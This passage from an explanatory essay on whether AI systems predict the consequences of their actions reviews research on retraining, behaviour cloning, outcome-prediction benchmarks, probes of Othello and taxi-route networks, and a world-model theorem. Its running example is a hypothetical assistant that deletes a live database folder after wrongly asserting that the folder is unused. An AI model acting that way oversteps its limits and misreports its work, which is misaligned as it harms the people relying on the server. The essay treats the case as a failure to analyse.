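The card game also shows how such a flaw can disappear if the agent plays many games and is retrained on the ones it wins. In the first round, it starts with a diamond in 1/3 of games and wins all of them. It starts with a heart in the other 2/3 and wins half of those. The wins are therefore split equally between the two openings, so after retraining the agent starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on an optimal policy in tasks of a fixed length, if the starting policy gives every action some chance.

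They also tested retraining on small neural networks. In one experiment, a network was trained to open a padlock with 15 switches, using recordings of experts who knew the code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, but the other five changed, and the recordings gave the network no way to work out their settings in a new game. Because the lock always opened for the experts, the network still learned to predict that it would open once the switches were set. Douglas and colleagues then let the network play, marked its failures as failures, and trained it on the results. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, but it became much less likely to predict that it had got the code right. Their measure of self-delusion, which compares the predicted chance of success with the real one, fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

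In a second experiment, on noughts and crosses, two rounds of retraining raised the network's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 in games where it went first, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The measure of incoherence did not fall, though the theory guarantees a fall only in the long run.

It matters that the network learned from real results. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own output as if it were ordinary text will only reinforce its errors. Training on a thousand more pages that name Maxwell as the author would make the error worse, but it would help if a single reader opened the paper and marked the answer wrong.

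### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, showed that a system can learn from recordings, without acting, how to find out what causes what, provided that it can act later on.

In their main experiment, five variables, A to E, influenced one another in a pattern that changed every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best variable to change. The researchers trained a network by behaviour cloning on recordings of the expert in which D never influenced E. They then tested it on patterns in which E depended mainly on D.

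The network got close to the best possible reward. It ran its own experiments, and its later choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of any of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far or relying on correlations. No recording had shown D affecting E, so the network could not have copied that fact from the expert. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations it had never seen. The strategy no longer worked when the network could only watch at test time.

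This doesn't contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in these recordings started out knowing as little about the episode as the imitator did. The recording contains everything the expert learned and the actions that revealed it. The assistant that has to free up disk space can learn to check which programs are using a folder if it imitates administrators who did so before deleting anything. If those administrators already knew which folders were unused, it learns to delete folders without checking.

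Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations can teach a network reasons it could not learn from actions alone. In one task, the network had to pick the odd one out among several objects. In training, the right object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so the network could not tell from the recordings alone which feature mattered. Networks that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape chose by shape when a different object was the odd one out in each feature. Explanations mentioning colour or texture likewise led networks to choose by those features.

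Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text, showed a similar ability. The researchers described the objects to it in words and gave it four worked examples of experiments. In these examples, the feature that mattered was always one of two of the three features, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues add that reading about an experiment still provides its results, and the internet is full of such reports, from scientific papers to accounts of how people fixed their software.

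Their experiments involved only a handful of variables and a short list of possible actions, and no variable could affect itself, even indirectly. They also expect systems that learn from their own actions to develop better strategies than systems that learn only from recordings. But the experiments refute the general argument that a system trained only to imitate can never learn to discover the effects of its actions.

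### What language models inherit

Imitating human text leaves language models open to self-delusion, because its writers knew many things they did not write down. The text also gives the models many examples of people testing, checking and explaining. Reinforcement learning then trains the models on their own actions, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this makes them more capable partly by removing delusions and incoherence. They showed this only for small networks and games, and left full-scale language models for later work.

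How much this later training repairs probably depends on the source of the reward. If a program runs the model's code and the code fails, the model gets no reward for claiming that it works. If a person rewards whichever answer sounds best, a confident paragraph about Maxwell may be rewarded. Reinforcement learning then rewards plausibility and could leave the original error in place or even strengthen it.

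Causal confusion is harder to judge. During a long task, a language model usually reads a transcript of its earlier actions before each new one, and seeing past actions misled the cloned drivers. But the transcript also contains the results of those actions, and the model's training text is far more varied than recordings of one task. The driving experiments can't show whether the similarity or the differences matter more.

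Suppose the assistant on the full server writes "this folder is no longer in use" without checking which programs use "old_backup". That sentence is only a guess, whereas the output of a command listing those programs would be evidence from the server. An administrator who wrote the same words would usually have checked first, so a model that has learned from administrators may go on to delete the folder as though it had checked too.

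## Predicting what an action will lead to

Before the assistant deletes "old_backup", someone could ask it what would happen if it did. Its answer would be an outcome prediction, a statement of what would follow from a given action in a given situation. An outcome prediction can be about an action that nobody has ever taken in that situation.

The formal definition has two parts, because an action changes the world and the system then sees only some of the change. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a takes the environment from state s to state s′, and Ω(o | s′) for the probability that the system observes o once the environment is in state s′. The probability of an observation is then a sum over all the states that the action might lead to:

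P(o | s, a) = Σ Ω(o | s′) T(s′ | s, a).

The action a is an intervention, but a model given only part of the state can mistakenly treat its own choice as evidence about the rest, as in the example of the boxes.

Predicting the new state and predicting the next observation are different tasks when an action has no visible effect. The usual command for deleting a folder on a server prints nothing when it succeeds, so a model that predicts no output will be right whether the folder held unneeded files or the live database. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of deleting report.txt, where the effect shows up only when a later command tries to display the file and gets an error. To find out whether a model predicts such an effect, a tester has to ask about the new state or about a later action that depends on it. The effect can stay hidden for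 a long time. On Linux, a running program can keep using a deleted file until the program closes it, so a database might fail only when somebody restarts it.

### What a test of prediction can measure

In the least demanding test, a model has to predict how a record would usually continue. Most things stay the same from one moment to the next, so a model can do well without taking the action into account. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the board game Diplomacy, a forecast that left the board unchanged scored 81.5 out of 100 on a measure that compares boards piece by piece. *RLVR-World* (2025) addresses this problem by scoring text-game actions that change something separately from those that don't. GPT-4, now an old model, got 73.9% of the unchanged cases right and 51.6% of the changed ones.

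A test can also require the model to predict the result of a common action, such as deleting a type of folder that administrators often delete. The model then has to connect the action with an effect, but it may do so only from how often that effect follows the action, because in the records such deletions free space and break nothing.

It is harder to predict the result of an action that nobody would take, such as deleting the customer archive. The records contain few or no examples of such actions, so the model has to work out the result from how things depend on each other.

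Finally, a test can involve a long chain of predictions, each starting from the state predicted before it. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it has only about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 steps without an error.

Premise 2 requires a system to predict what an action would cause. The ability to continue a record is little evidence of this, since the continuation may not depend on the action. A system must also be able to predict the results of usual actions, but this is only weak evidence that it meets the premise. Unusual actions matter most, because the premise also covers actions that a sensible system would reject. An assistant that leaves the customer archive alone only because administrators never delete it does not yet understand what deleting it would do. Predicting long chains of consequences matters when the damage comes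 late, but a system that fails at this may still understand each step. For example, a chess player who loses track after six moves can still see that the next move loses the queen.

### Commands and programs

In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of the changes in simple text games. At that accuracy, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

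In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) has since trained language models specifically to predict what actions lead to, which Patel said nobody did. The team used more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and phone screens. The model is given a description of the environment, the history and the next action, and predicts the environment's response. A separate language model then compares the prediction with the real response. The larger of the two Qwen models averaged 58.71 out of 100, against 54.74 for the same model without this training. GPT-5.4 got 58.25 without the Qwen Team's training, so general-purpose models had already learned a good deal about how environments respond.

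The Qwen Team also looked for predictions a model makes while working on a task. It trained a smaller model, with 35 billion parameters, to predict single responses without tools. It then gave the model the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and read the reasoning the model wrote before each action. Wherever this reasoning stated what the environment would do next, the team compared the statement with what happened. The share of these predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% before the extra training to 78.3% after it, and the share of tasks the model completed rose from 33.25% to 39.55%.

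One task was to set up a mailing list on a server running Postfix, a program that handles email. Both versions of the model told Postfix where to send mail for the list, but Postfix rejected the address as an unknown user. The version without the extra training predicted that Postfix chooses a route before it checks the recipient, so it kept changing the routing until it ran out of time. The other version predicted that Postfix checks the recipient first and that mail for an unknown user never reaches the routing stage. That specific prediction ruled out changing the routing, which had looked like a sensible fix. This version instead added the list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and the mail went through.

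The rise to 78.3% calls for more caution because the developer reported it and it covers only the turns on which the model wrote an explicit prediction. Suppose a model takes 100 turns, states a prediction on 20 of them and gets 15 right. Its accuracy is 75%, but on the other 80 turns it may have predicted nothing or represented the outcome internally without writing it down. The two versions also worked through the tasks differently, so the later one may have made more of the easy predictions. The Qwen Team calls the figures direct evidence that better prediction caused the better performance, but it also says that predicting responses exercises reasoning, knowledge and the handling of long texts, any of which could have helped with the tasks. Even a correct prediction may not guide the action that follows it.

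In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a more complete record to check predictions against, because every program in their test had actually been run. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on the logs of about 500,000 programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning tasks. Given a new program, a summary of the data and the time limit, the model predicts what the terminal will print, including any error message and the program's score.

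On 1,700 programs that were not in the training data, the small model's predicted output matched the real one 77.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model without this training, was right 41.1% of the time. Copying the output of the most similar program in the training data gave the right answer only 28.0% of the time, since changing one line can produce a different error. The small model had therefore learned more than how to find a near match. It predicted every syntax error, because those are visible in the code, and did worst on programs that ran out of time, because it had to estimate how long they would take.

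But these were new programs for familiar tasks, written by similar agents, so they mostly test how well a model predicts the results of usual actions. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues had left out of training, the small model's accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. Some of its advantage therefore came from knowledge of particular tasks.

More than half of the training programs had crashed. Ko and colleagues deliberately kept the crashed ones because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate about faulty programs, the ones an agent most needs to recognise. The administrators' records also lack failures, since no deletion in them did damage.

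These results are hard to reconcile with LeCun's reported claim that almost no current agentic system can predict the outcome of its actions. However, they come from computing, and he has made an exception for coding. They also come from environments in which only the agent acts.

### Predicting a game with other players

In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret, and the game carries them out at the same time, so whether an army can move often depends on what another player ordered. Ni and colleagues took positions from games between people and asked language models to predict the next board. The models saw every player's orders in one version of the test, and in the other only those of the player they were advising, which is all that player would know in a real game.

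| Share of boards predicted exactly | All orders known | Own orders only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol, without extra training | 40.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on recorded games | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Assuming that every known order succeeds | 51.1% | 7.7% |

GPT-6-Sol did worse overall than the crude rule in the bottom row, which does well when the players' orders cannot interfere with each other. In the phases where armies move and fight, the rule predicted only 4.8% of boards correctly even with all the orders known, compared with 10.1% for GPT-6-Sol and 30.8% for the trained Qwen model. Both models had therefore learned something about how orders interact, although neither was reliable.

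The low scores in the right-hand column are weaker evidence about understanding, because even someone who knew the rules perfectly would get many boards wrong without knowing the other players' orders. To predict the next board, a model has to predict what the others will order and then how all the orders together will change the board, and it may be good at one and bad at the other.

In Diplomacy, researchers can also check predictions about actions that nobody took, because a program can apply the rules to work out what other orders would have done. Ni and colleagues replaced a player's orders and asked the models to predict the new result. In cases where the replacement made no difference to the next board, the trained Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time when it was given only that player's orders, and 29.4% of the time when it was also given the other players' orders.

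Uncertainty about the other players can't fully justify the higher figure. Players write their orders in secret, so changing one player's orders doesn't change what the others have already written. A model should therefore keep the same guess about the others' orders when it compares the two options. Ni and colleagues suggest that the models guessed those orders wrongly or made a different guess for each option. In the second case, the prediction mixes the effect of the player's own action with the effect of an imagined change in everyone else's. Knowing the others' orders did not help GPT-6-Sol, which predicted a difference that did not exist in 40.4% of cases without them and in 83.3% with them.

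Errors also built up when the models had to predict five steps ahead from their own predictions. With every player's orders, the trained Qwen3-8B's score on the piece-by-piece measure fell only slightly, from 97.9 out of 100 when it was given the true board before each step to 94.1 when it used its own predictions. With only one player's orders, its score fell from 86.5 to 55.4.

The researchers then tested whether plans made inside a model would work in the real game. An agent played against six opponents controlled by a program that imitates human players, and succeeded if it kept at least as many supply centres (map locations that players compete for) as it started with. When the models received only the agent's own orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the trained models and GPT-6-Sol than in the real game. The researchers replayed the orders from those simulated games under the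 real rules, and these orders succeeded far less often than orders chosen in the real game.

Choosing the action with the best predicted result makes this kind of optimism worse. Suppose ten moves are all worth zero points, and a model overrates or underrates each by one point at random. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (½)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the agent will almost always pick an overrated move. Ni and colleagues saw the same pattern when the agent chose among several candidate moves without access to the others' orders. The more candidates it considered, the higher the model rated the chosen move, but the real gain did not grow. When a well-trained model was given the others' orders, choosing the best of ten candidates by its predictions worked nearly as well as choosing with the real rules.

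### Outcomes that only sound right

A sceptic might say that a predicted outcome is just more text. A model that can write a plausible action can also write a plausible result, so a fluent description of what a deletion would do may show no more understanding than the deletion itself.

Long and colleagues had a language model stand in for a text game in which an agent moves objects around a house. The agent typed commands, and the model wrote what happened. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in this simulated game, compared with 93% in the real one. But when the researchers replayed the commands from the simulated game in the real game, only 3% of the tasks were completed. In one case, the agent used a "put" command that the game does not support. The model wrote that a box of tissues was now in its place, and its later descriptions were consistent with that, but in the real game the agent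 would still have been holding the box.

The 3% figure is also evidence against the sceptic's view. Unlike in Smallville, the researchers could check the prediction by seeing whether the tissue box moved in the game, without asking anyone how believable the prediction was.

Despite this result, language models can do more than produce consistent fiction. Long and colleagues gave the model notes drawn from 40 recorded games and a running record of the current state, without further training. The agent then completed 88% of its tasks in the imitation, and the same commands completed 85% in the real game. *From Word to World* (2025) likewise found that language models trained to predict how text environments change can keep track of the state over long interactions. Their reliability depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the relevant behaviour the training data covered.

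Checking predictions against reality helps only if the scoring requires them to be correct. The Qwen Team's benchmark rates realism and factual accuracy separately, and all three language models that the team tried as judges gave factual accuracy the lowest marks of the five criteria. Ratings on different criteria may not be strictly comparable, but the sceptic would expect this pattern. The benchmark also accepts plausible answers where the model cannot know the facts. The output of a calculation has to match exactly, but for files that were on the machine before the session began, the judge checks only the format and whether the contents are plausible. This is fair to the model, but it means that a believable list of old backups would pass even if "old_backup" contained the live database.

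Ni and colleagues also tested models on Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The records show how prices moved after real trades, but predictions about a trade that nobody made cannot be checked, because no program can work out how prices would have moved.

A system can also predict correctly by assuming that a program will do what similar programs usually do. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of a small programming language so that the actual result differed from the usual one. In one version, the plus and minus signs swapped meanings. They gave 11 language models the new rules with each program and asked for the final values of its variables. The best accuracy under the normal rules was about 90%, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed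 the rules and made the programs more complex. When the models had to write out every step of a long run, most got no runs completely right, and the best model got 35% right. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov (2026), at the same university, found that open models relied on familiar meanings in a similar way when predicting whether a program would break the rules.

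The folder on the full server presents the same difficulty as swapping plus and minus, since "old_backup" has a familiar meaning that no longer applies. An assistant that has seen the link and still predicts that deletion would be harmless would make the same kind of mistake as a model that reads the new rule and adds anyway. However, the swap is an artificial test that people would also make mistakes on, and the models in the earlier paper are now old.

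A system can also be trained on the difference between its predictions and the results. In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) have a language model design molecules and predict each one's properties before a scoring program evaluates it. Part of the model's reward depends on how close its prediction came. This partly meets Sutton's demand that a system correct predictions that turn out wrong, at least during training.

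### Looking before predicting

Many wrong predictions come from missing facts about the current state, such as the link to "old_backup". For each action under consideration, the language model in *Agentic World Modeling* therefore queries the real environment with read-only commands, then predicts the result without carrying out the action. The researchers tested this on customer-service, app and office tasks, using the predictions to simulate several attempts at each task and choose among them. Success rates were on average 40 percentage points higher than with a language model that predicted from a fixed description.

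The order of the lookups matters because one fact often shows where to find the next. Suppose the relevant fact lies at the end of a chain of three lookups, each pointing to one of ten possible places. A system that follows the chain needs at most four reads. If a system must instead choose in advance everything it will read, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible paths, and Li, Inan and their co-authors prove that it may have to read a fixed share of them to predict reliably.

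On the full server, listing the open files would show that the database is using "old_backup", and reading the database's settings would show that the path it uses is a link to that folder. Neither check changes anything.

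## Finding a model of the world inside a network

Suppose the assistant on the full server reads the database's settings and finds that "old_backup" holds live files. Its internal activity, the numbers its network computes between input and output, may now encode that the folder is in use. That would be a *state representation*, an internal encoding of how things are now. It would not be a world model, because the assistant could have it without encoding what deleting the folder would do.

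Researchers look for such encodings with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If a probe can detect from the assistant's activity whether the folder is in use, that activity contains the information. The assistant may still not use it, because a network passes along much of its input whether or not the output depends on it.

Researchers therefore also make *causal edits*, which intervene on the network instead of only observing it, as a probe does. They change the network's activity so that it encodes a different state, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match that state.

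### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

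A probe could identify whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network with random settings. That is still better than always guessing "empty", so even an untrained network contains some information about the board.

A failed probe is weak evidence too, because it may test for the wrong description. Li and colleagues found that the simplest probes, which only add up weighted activity, were wrong at least 20% of the time. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got much better results from such probes by describing each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

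Li and colleagues then edited the network's activity so that their probe read a white disc as black, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves legal on the edited board. Othello-GPT therefore uses its encoding of the board. The edit does not show whether the network could predict how a move would change the board, which a world model would have to do.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

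In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The taxi records they used give only pick-up and drop-off points, so they generated the routes themselves. Each training example lists an origin, a destination and a series of moves, such as north or southeast. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

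Each network's top choice for the next move was legal more than 99% of the time. This test is easier than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are so rarely full. A network that treats two different intersections as the same can likewise keep making legal moves until it reaches a place where the streets differ.

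The researchers therefore designed the *compression test*, which checks moves further ahead. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by going north and then east, the other by going east and then north. Any continuation that is legal for one is legal for the other. In the test, the network generates 30 continuations of the first route. It passes for that pair of routes only if it also gives every move in those continuations a probability above 1% when they follow the second route.

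This standard is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 moves each contain 1,500 moves in total, so a network that wrongly rejected one move in a thousand at random would pass only about 22% of pairs (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰). A failure therefore shows that the network treated the two routes differently at some point, but it does not show that the network placed the two taxis at different corners.

In the *detour test*, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with another legal one, always leaving a legal route to the destination. They then measured how often the network still produced a valid route.

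| Training routes | Route pairs passing the compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of moves replaced at random | Valid routes, 75% replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk network's success at the highest detour rate fell from 74% to 51% when the researchers replaced moves with the ones the network rated least likely.

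Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied, much as theorists have proposed extracting a world model from a policy by querying it. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map contained streets that were labelled northwest but headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. That map looked much more like Manhattan, so random errors alone did not explain the network's map. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

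The same tests distinguished two versions of Othello-GPT that had looked similar on simpler tests. The version trained on random games passed the compression test 98% of the time, and at least 96% of its games were valid however often the researchers replaced its moves. The version trained on championship games almost never passed the compression test, and only 5% of its games were valid when the researchers replaced one move in ten at random. Championship games leave out most of the positions that experts avoid, just as a demonstrator's driving leaves out most of the states that a clone's mistakes lead to. But there were also far fewer championship games, about 140,000 compared with 20 million random games, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from strategy and how much from the quantity of data.

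Language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4, now an old model, solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often accepted another clue after one set and rejected it after the other, so it passed the compression test for only 21% of the situations.

### A street map in the network's activity

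Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the network trained on random walks. They computed a pattern for each intersection by averaging the activity over moments when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. They could then tell where the taxi was at a given moment by finding the pattern that best matched the network's activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time on new rides.

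The researchers tested whether the network uses these patterns with an edit they call *teleportation*. Suppose two intersections are each one move from the destination, but a taxi must go east from the first and north from the second. When the taxi reaches the first intersection, the researchers subtract that intersection's pattern from the network's activity and add the second's. If the network uses these patterns, it should now send the taxi north. In 93% of 200 such cases, the network chose the move that fitted the new position. It never chose that move without the edit, and it chose it in 8% of cases when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections instead.

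These results show that the network has a state representation. If it also represented which intersection each move leads to, as a street map does, it would have a world model of this small world. Beckmann and colleagues looked for such a map in two ways.

- **Steering.** They inserted an intersection's pattern into the network, gave it a move and measured which other pattern grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets tested, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
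- **Probing.** They trained one probe for each of the eight directions to predict, from the network's activity during a ride, where a move in that direction would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, including for moves that the taxi did not make.

The second result comes close to outcome prediction, since it covers actions that nobody took. However, the network's activity also encodes each intersection's coordinates, so a probe could partly guess which intersection lies to the north without reading any street from the network. The steering test requires the network itself to get from one intersection to the next, so a high score is more convincing. A low score is less informative, because the test puts the network in an artificial situation. In a smaller network also trained on random walks, steering put the correct intersection in the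 top five only 39.7% of the time, although the probes were right 81.9% of the time.

The network also seems to use the streets to keep track of the taxi. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers could read the taxi's current position 99.8% of the time. Removing the network's record of earlier positions lowered that rate to 14.8%, while removing its record of earlier moves lowered it only to 99.0%. The network therefore computes the taxi's position mainly from its recent positions and the latest move, without retracing the whole route. This requires some encoding of where a move leads.

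Reaching a destination depends on a separate part of the network's activity, which Beckmann and colleagues call the *goal compass*. It encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set it to another direction, the taxi went that way, with a typical error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%. The compass favours moves towards the destination without comparing predicted routes, unlike the look-ahead that researchers have reported in some chess networks.

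### A missing map or a lost taxi

If the network has such a good map, its illegal moves need another explanation. Beckmann and colleagues attribute them to overlap between its patterns for different intersections. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections lie mostly within 244 of the network's 1,600 dimensions, so a strong signal for one intersection also produces weaker signals for others.

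Suppose the signal for the taxi's true position has a strength of 10, and another intersection's pattern overlaps with it by 0.6. The other intersection then has a signal of 6, so stray activity would have to add more than 4 to put it ahead. If the true signal drops to 4, the other drops to 2.4, and stray activity only has to add more than 1.6. When the wrong intersection is ahead, the network may output a move that is legal there but not at the true one. Many mix-ups do no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns.

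The true signal became especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such moments make up only 0.1% of those in rides like the training rides, but 5.4% of those in rides like the ones used to reconstruct the map, which had much more distant destinations. That 5.4% accounted for 57.4% of the failures in which the taxi left the map. Repeated detours also push the taxi into this unfamiliar situation, because the move the network rates least likely usually leads away from the destination.

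The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, of which 94 failed. In every pair, the network encoded both taxis at the same, correct intersection when the continuation began. They then kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations. The share of pairs that passed fell from 98% for the nearest destinations to 17% for the farthest, although the network still encoded the starting position correctly almost every time. This agrees with an earlier result from Vafa and colleagues, whose random-walk network passed every time when they compared only the next move.

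A good score can also be misleading. Early in training, a smaller network passed on 40% of pairs of routes, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the map. A pair can pass if the network accepts the same wrong continuations after both routes.

To check their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues cleared the stray activity from the position signal just before an illegal move. This cut the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. They also strengthened the correct position after every move of a ride. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the share of route pairs passing the compression test rose from 52% to 69%.

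These gains are good evidence that losing track of the taxi causes many of the failures. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, even though the researchers were giving the network the taxi's location. The edit may be too crude to fully repair the signal, or the network may have other faults, including some missing or wrong streets in its map.

The two groups agree that the network behaves badly off its usual paths, but they disagree about what this shows. Vafa and colleagues use a behavioural definition, under which a network has recovered a map if it accepts all the legal routes and no others. The random-walk network doesn't meet that definition, whatever is inside it. Vafa and colleagues also describe its underlying world model as incoherent, and Beckmann and colleagues reject this inference. They think the network has a faithful map but sometimes loses track of its position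 on it.

The way to fix a network that gives an impossible route depends on which account is right. The network needs to learn the streets if it has no map, or to track the taxi's position better if it has a map but loses track of the taxi. The same distinction applies to the assistant that deletes the live database sixty commands after reading about the link. It may never have represented what deletion does, or it may have represented this correctly but lost track of which folder held the live files.

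### Good predictions from a poor model

The detailed reanalysis covers only the network trained on random walks. Beckmann and colleagues also ran their main tests on the two networks trained on shortest routes and got very different results. In the network trained on exact shortest routes, they could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections, and the street probes were right 23.5% of the time. That network still finds the true shortest route 97% of the time under normal conditions. Its fairly good goal compass helps it head the right way, but its failures on detours do seem to be linked to a poor map.

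In the same network, being able to read information did not establish that the network used it. Using one method to calculate the intersections' patterns, the researchers could read the taxi's position correctly 69.6% of the time. But teleportation with those patterns produced the intended move in only 4.5% of cases, hardly more than the 2.5% without any edit. Another set of patterns gave less accurate readings, at 53.9%, but teleportation with them worked in 35.5% of cases.

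Planetary orbits are another case of excellent prediction without the expected model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). The researchers then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best described its outputs.

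Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search recovered this law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. For the orbit network, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In three of these formulas, the force did not depend on distance.

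A network can predict orbits without Newton's law because planets follow ellipses, as Johannes Kepler worked out long before Newton explained why. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained new networks to see when they encode the ellipse and when they encode the force. Networks given 100 past positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, while networks given only the last two positions did the reverse. The networks that encoded the ellipse also predicted distant future positions more accurately, so someone choosing by accuracy would have picked them.

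The difference would matter after an intervention. If a rocket suddenly made a planet on a circular orbit 10% faster, the planet would swing out to about 1.5 times its old distance from the sun. Newton's law gives this result from the planet's position and new speed, whereas a curve fitted to its past positions would keep it on the circle. The training data include no such changes in speed, so testing on more orbits of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

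The force test is itself a test of behaviour, and the taxi network shows that a network can do badly on such a test and still have a good internal model. But evidence from inside the original orbit network supports the force test's result. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly, at least in any form that a simple probe could read. It could not have calculated the force without accurate distances.

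Vafa and colleagues also took networks already trained on Othello and trained them further to output the whole board. One network often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They take this as a sign that such networks learn to group situations by which moves are legal next and miss finer details. The taxi network also groups intersections by their legal next moves, yet it distinguishes nearly all of them, so grouping alone doesn't show that the details are missing.

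Behaviour can therefore make a network's model of the world seem better or worse than it is. The network with the best routes had a poor map, while the one whose routes implied impossible streets had a good map. Researchers could settle much of this by looking inside the networks only because they already had the street map of Manhattan and knew what to look for. There is no equally complete map of everything a command on a company's server might affect, so probes of the assistant could test only for consequences that somebody had thought to check.

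## Whether acting well requires predicting outcomes

A mathematical proof could avoid the limits of probes by showing that any system that acts well enough must have learned what its actions lead to, whatever its internal structure.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that the theorem proves much less. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. This fixed response is all the theorem means by a model, so a controller that did the same thing in every state could count as having one.

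Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a result about world models that predict what each action leads to, not models that only encode the current state.

### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

The theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent can always see the current state. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and these probabilities never change.

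The agent receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a chain of sub-goals, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in the chain. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, clean the living room and return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. Goals can also allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order.

The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n. Anyone who can query its policy can then estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

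√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits:

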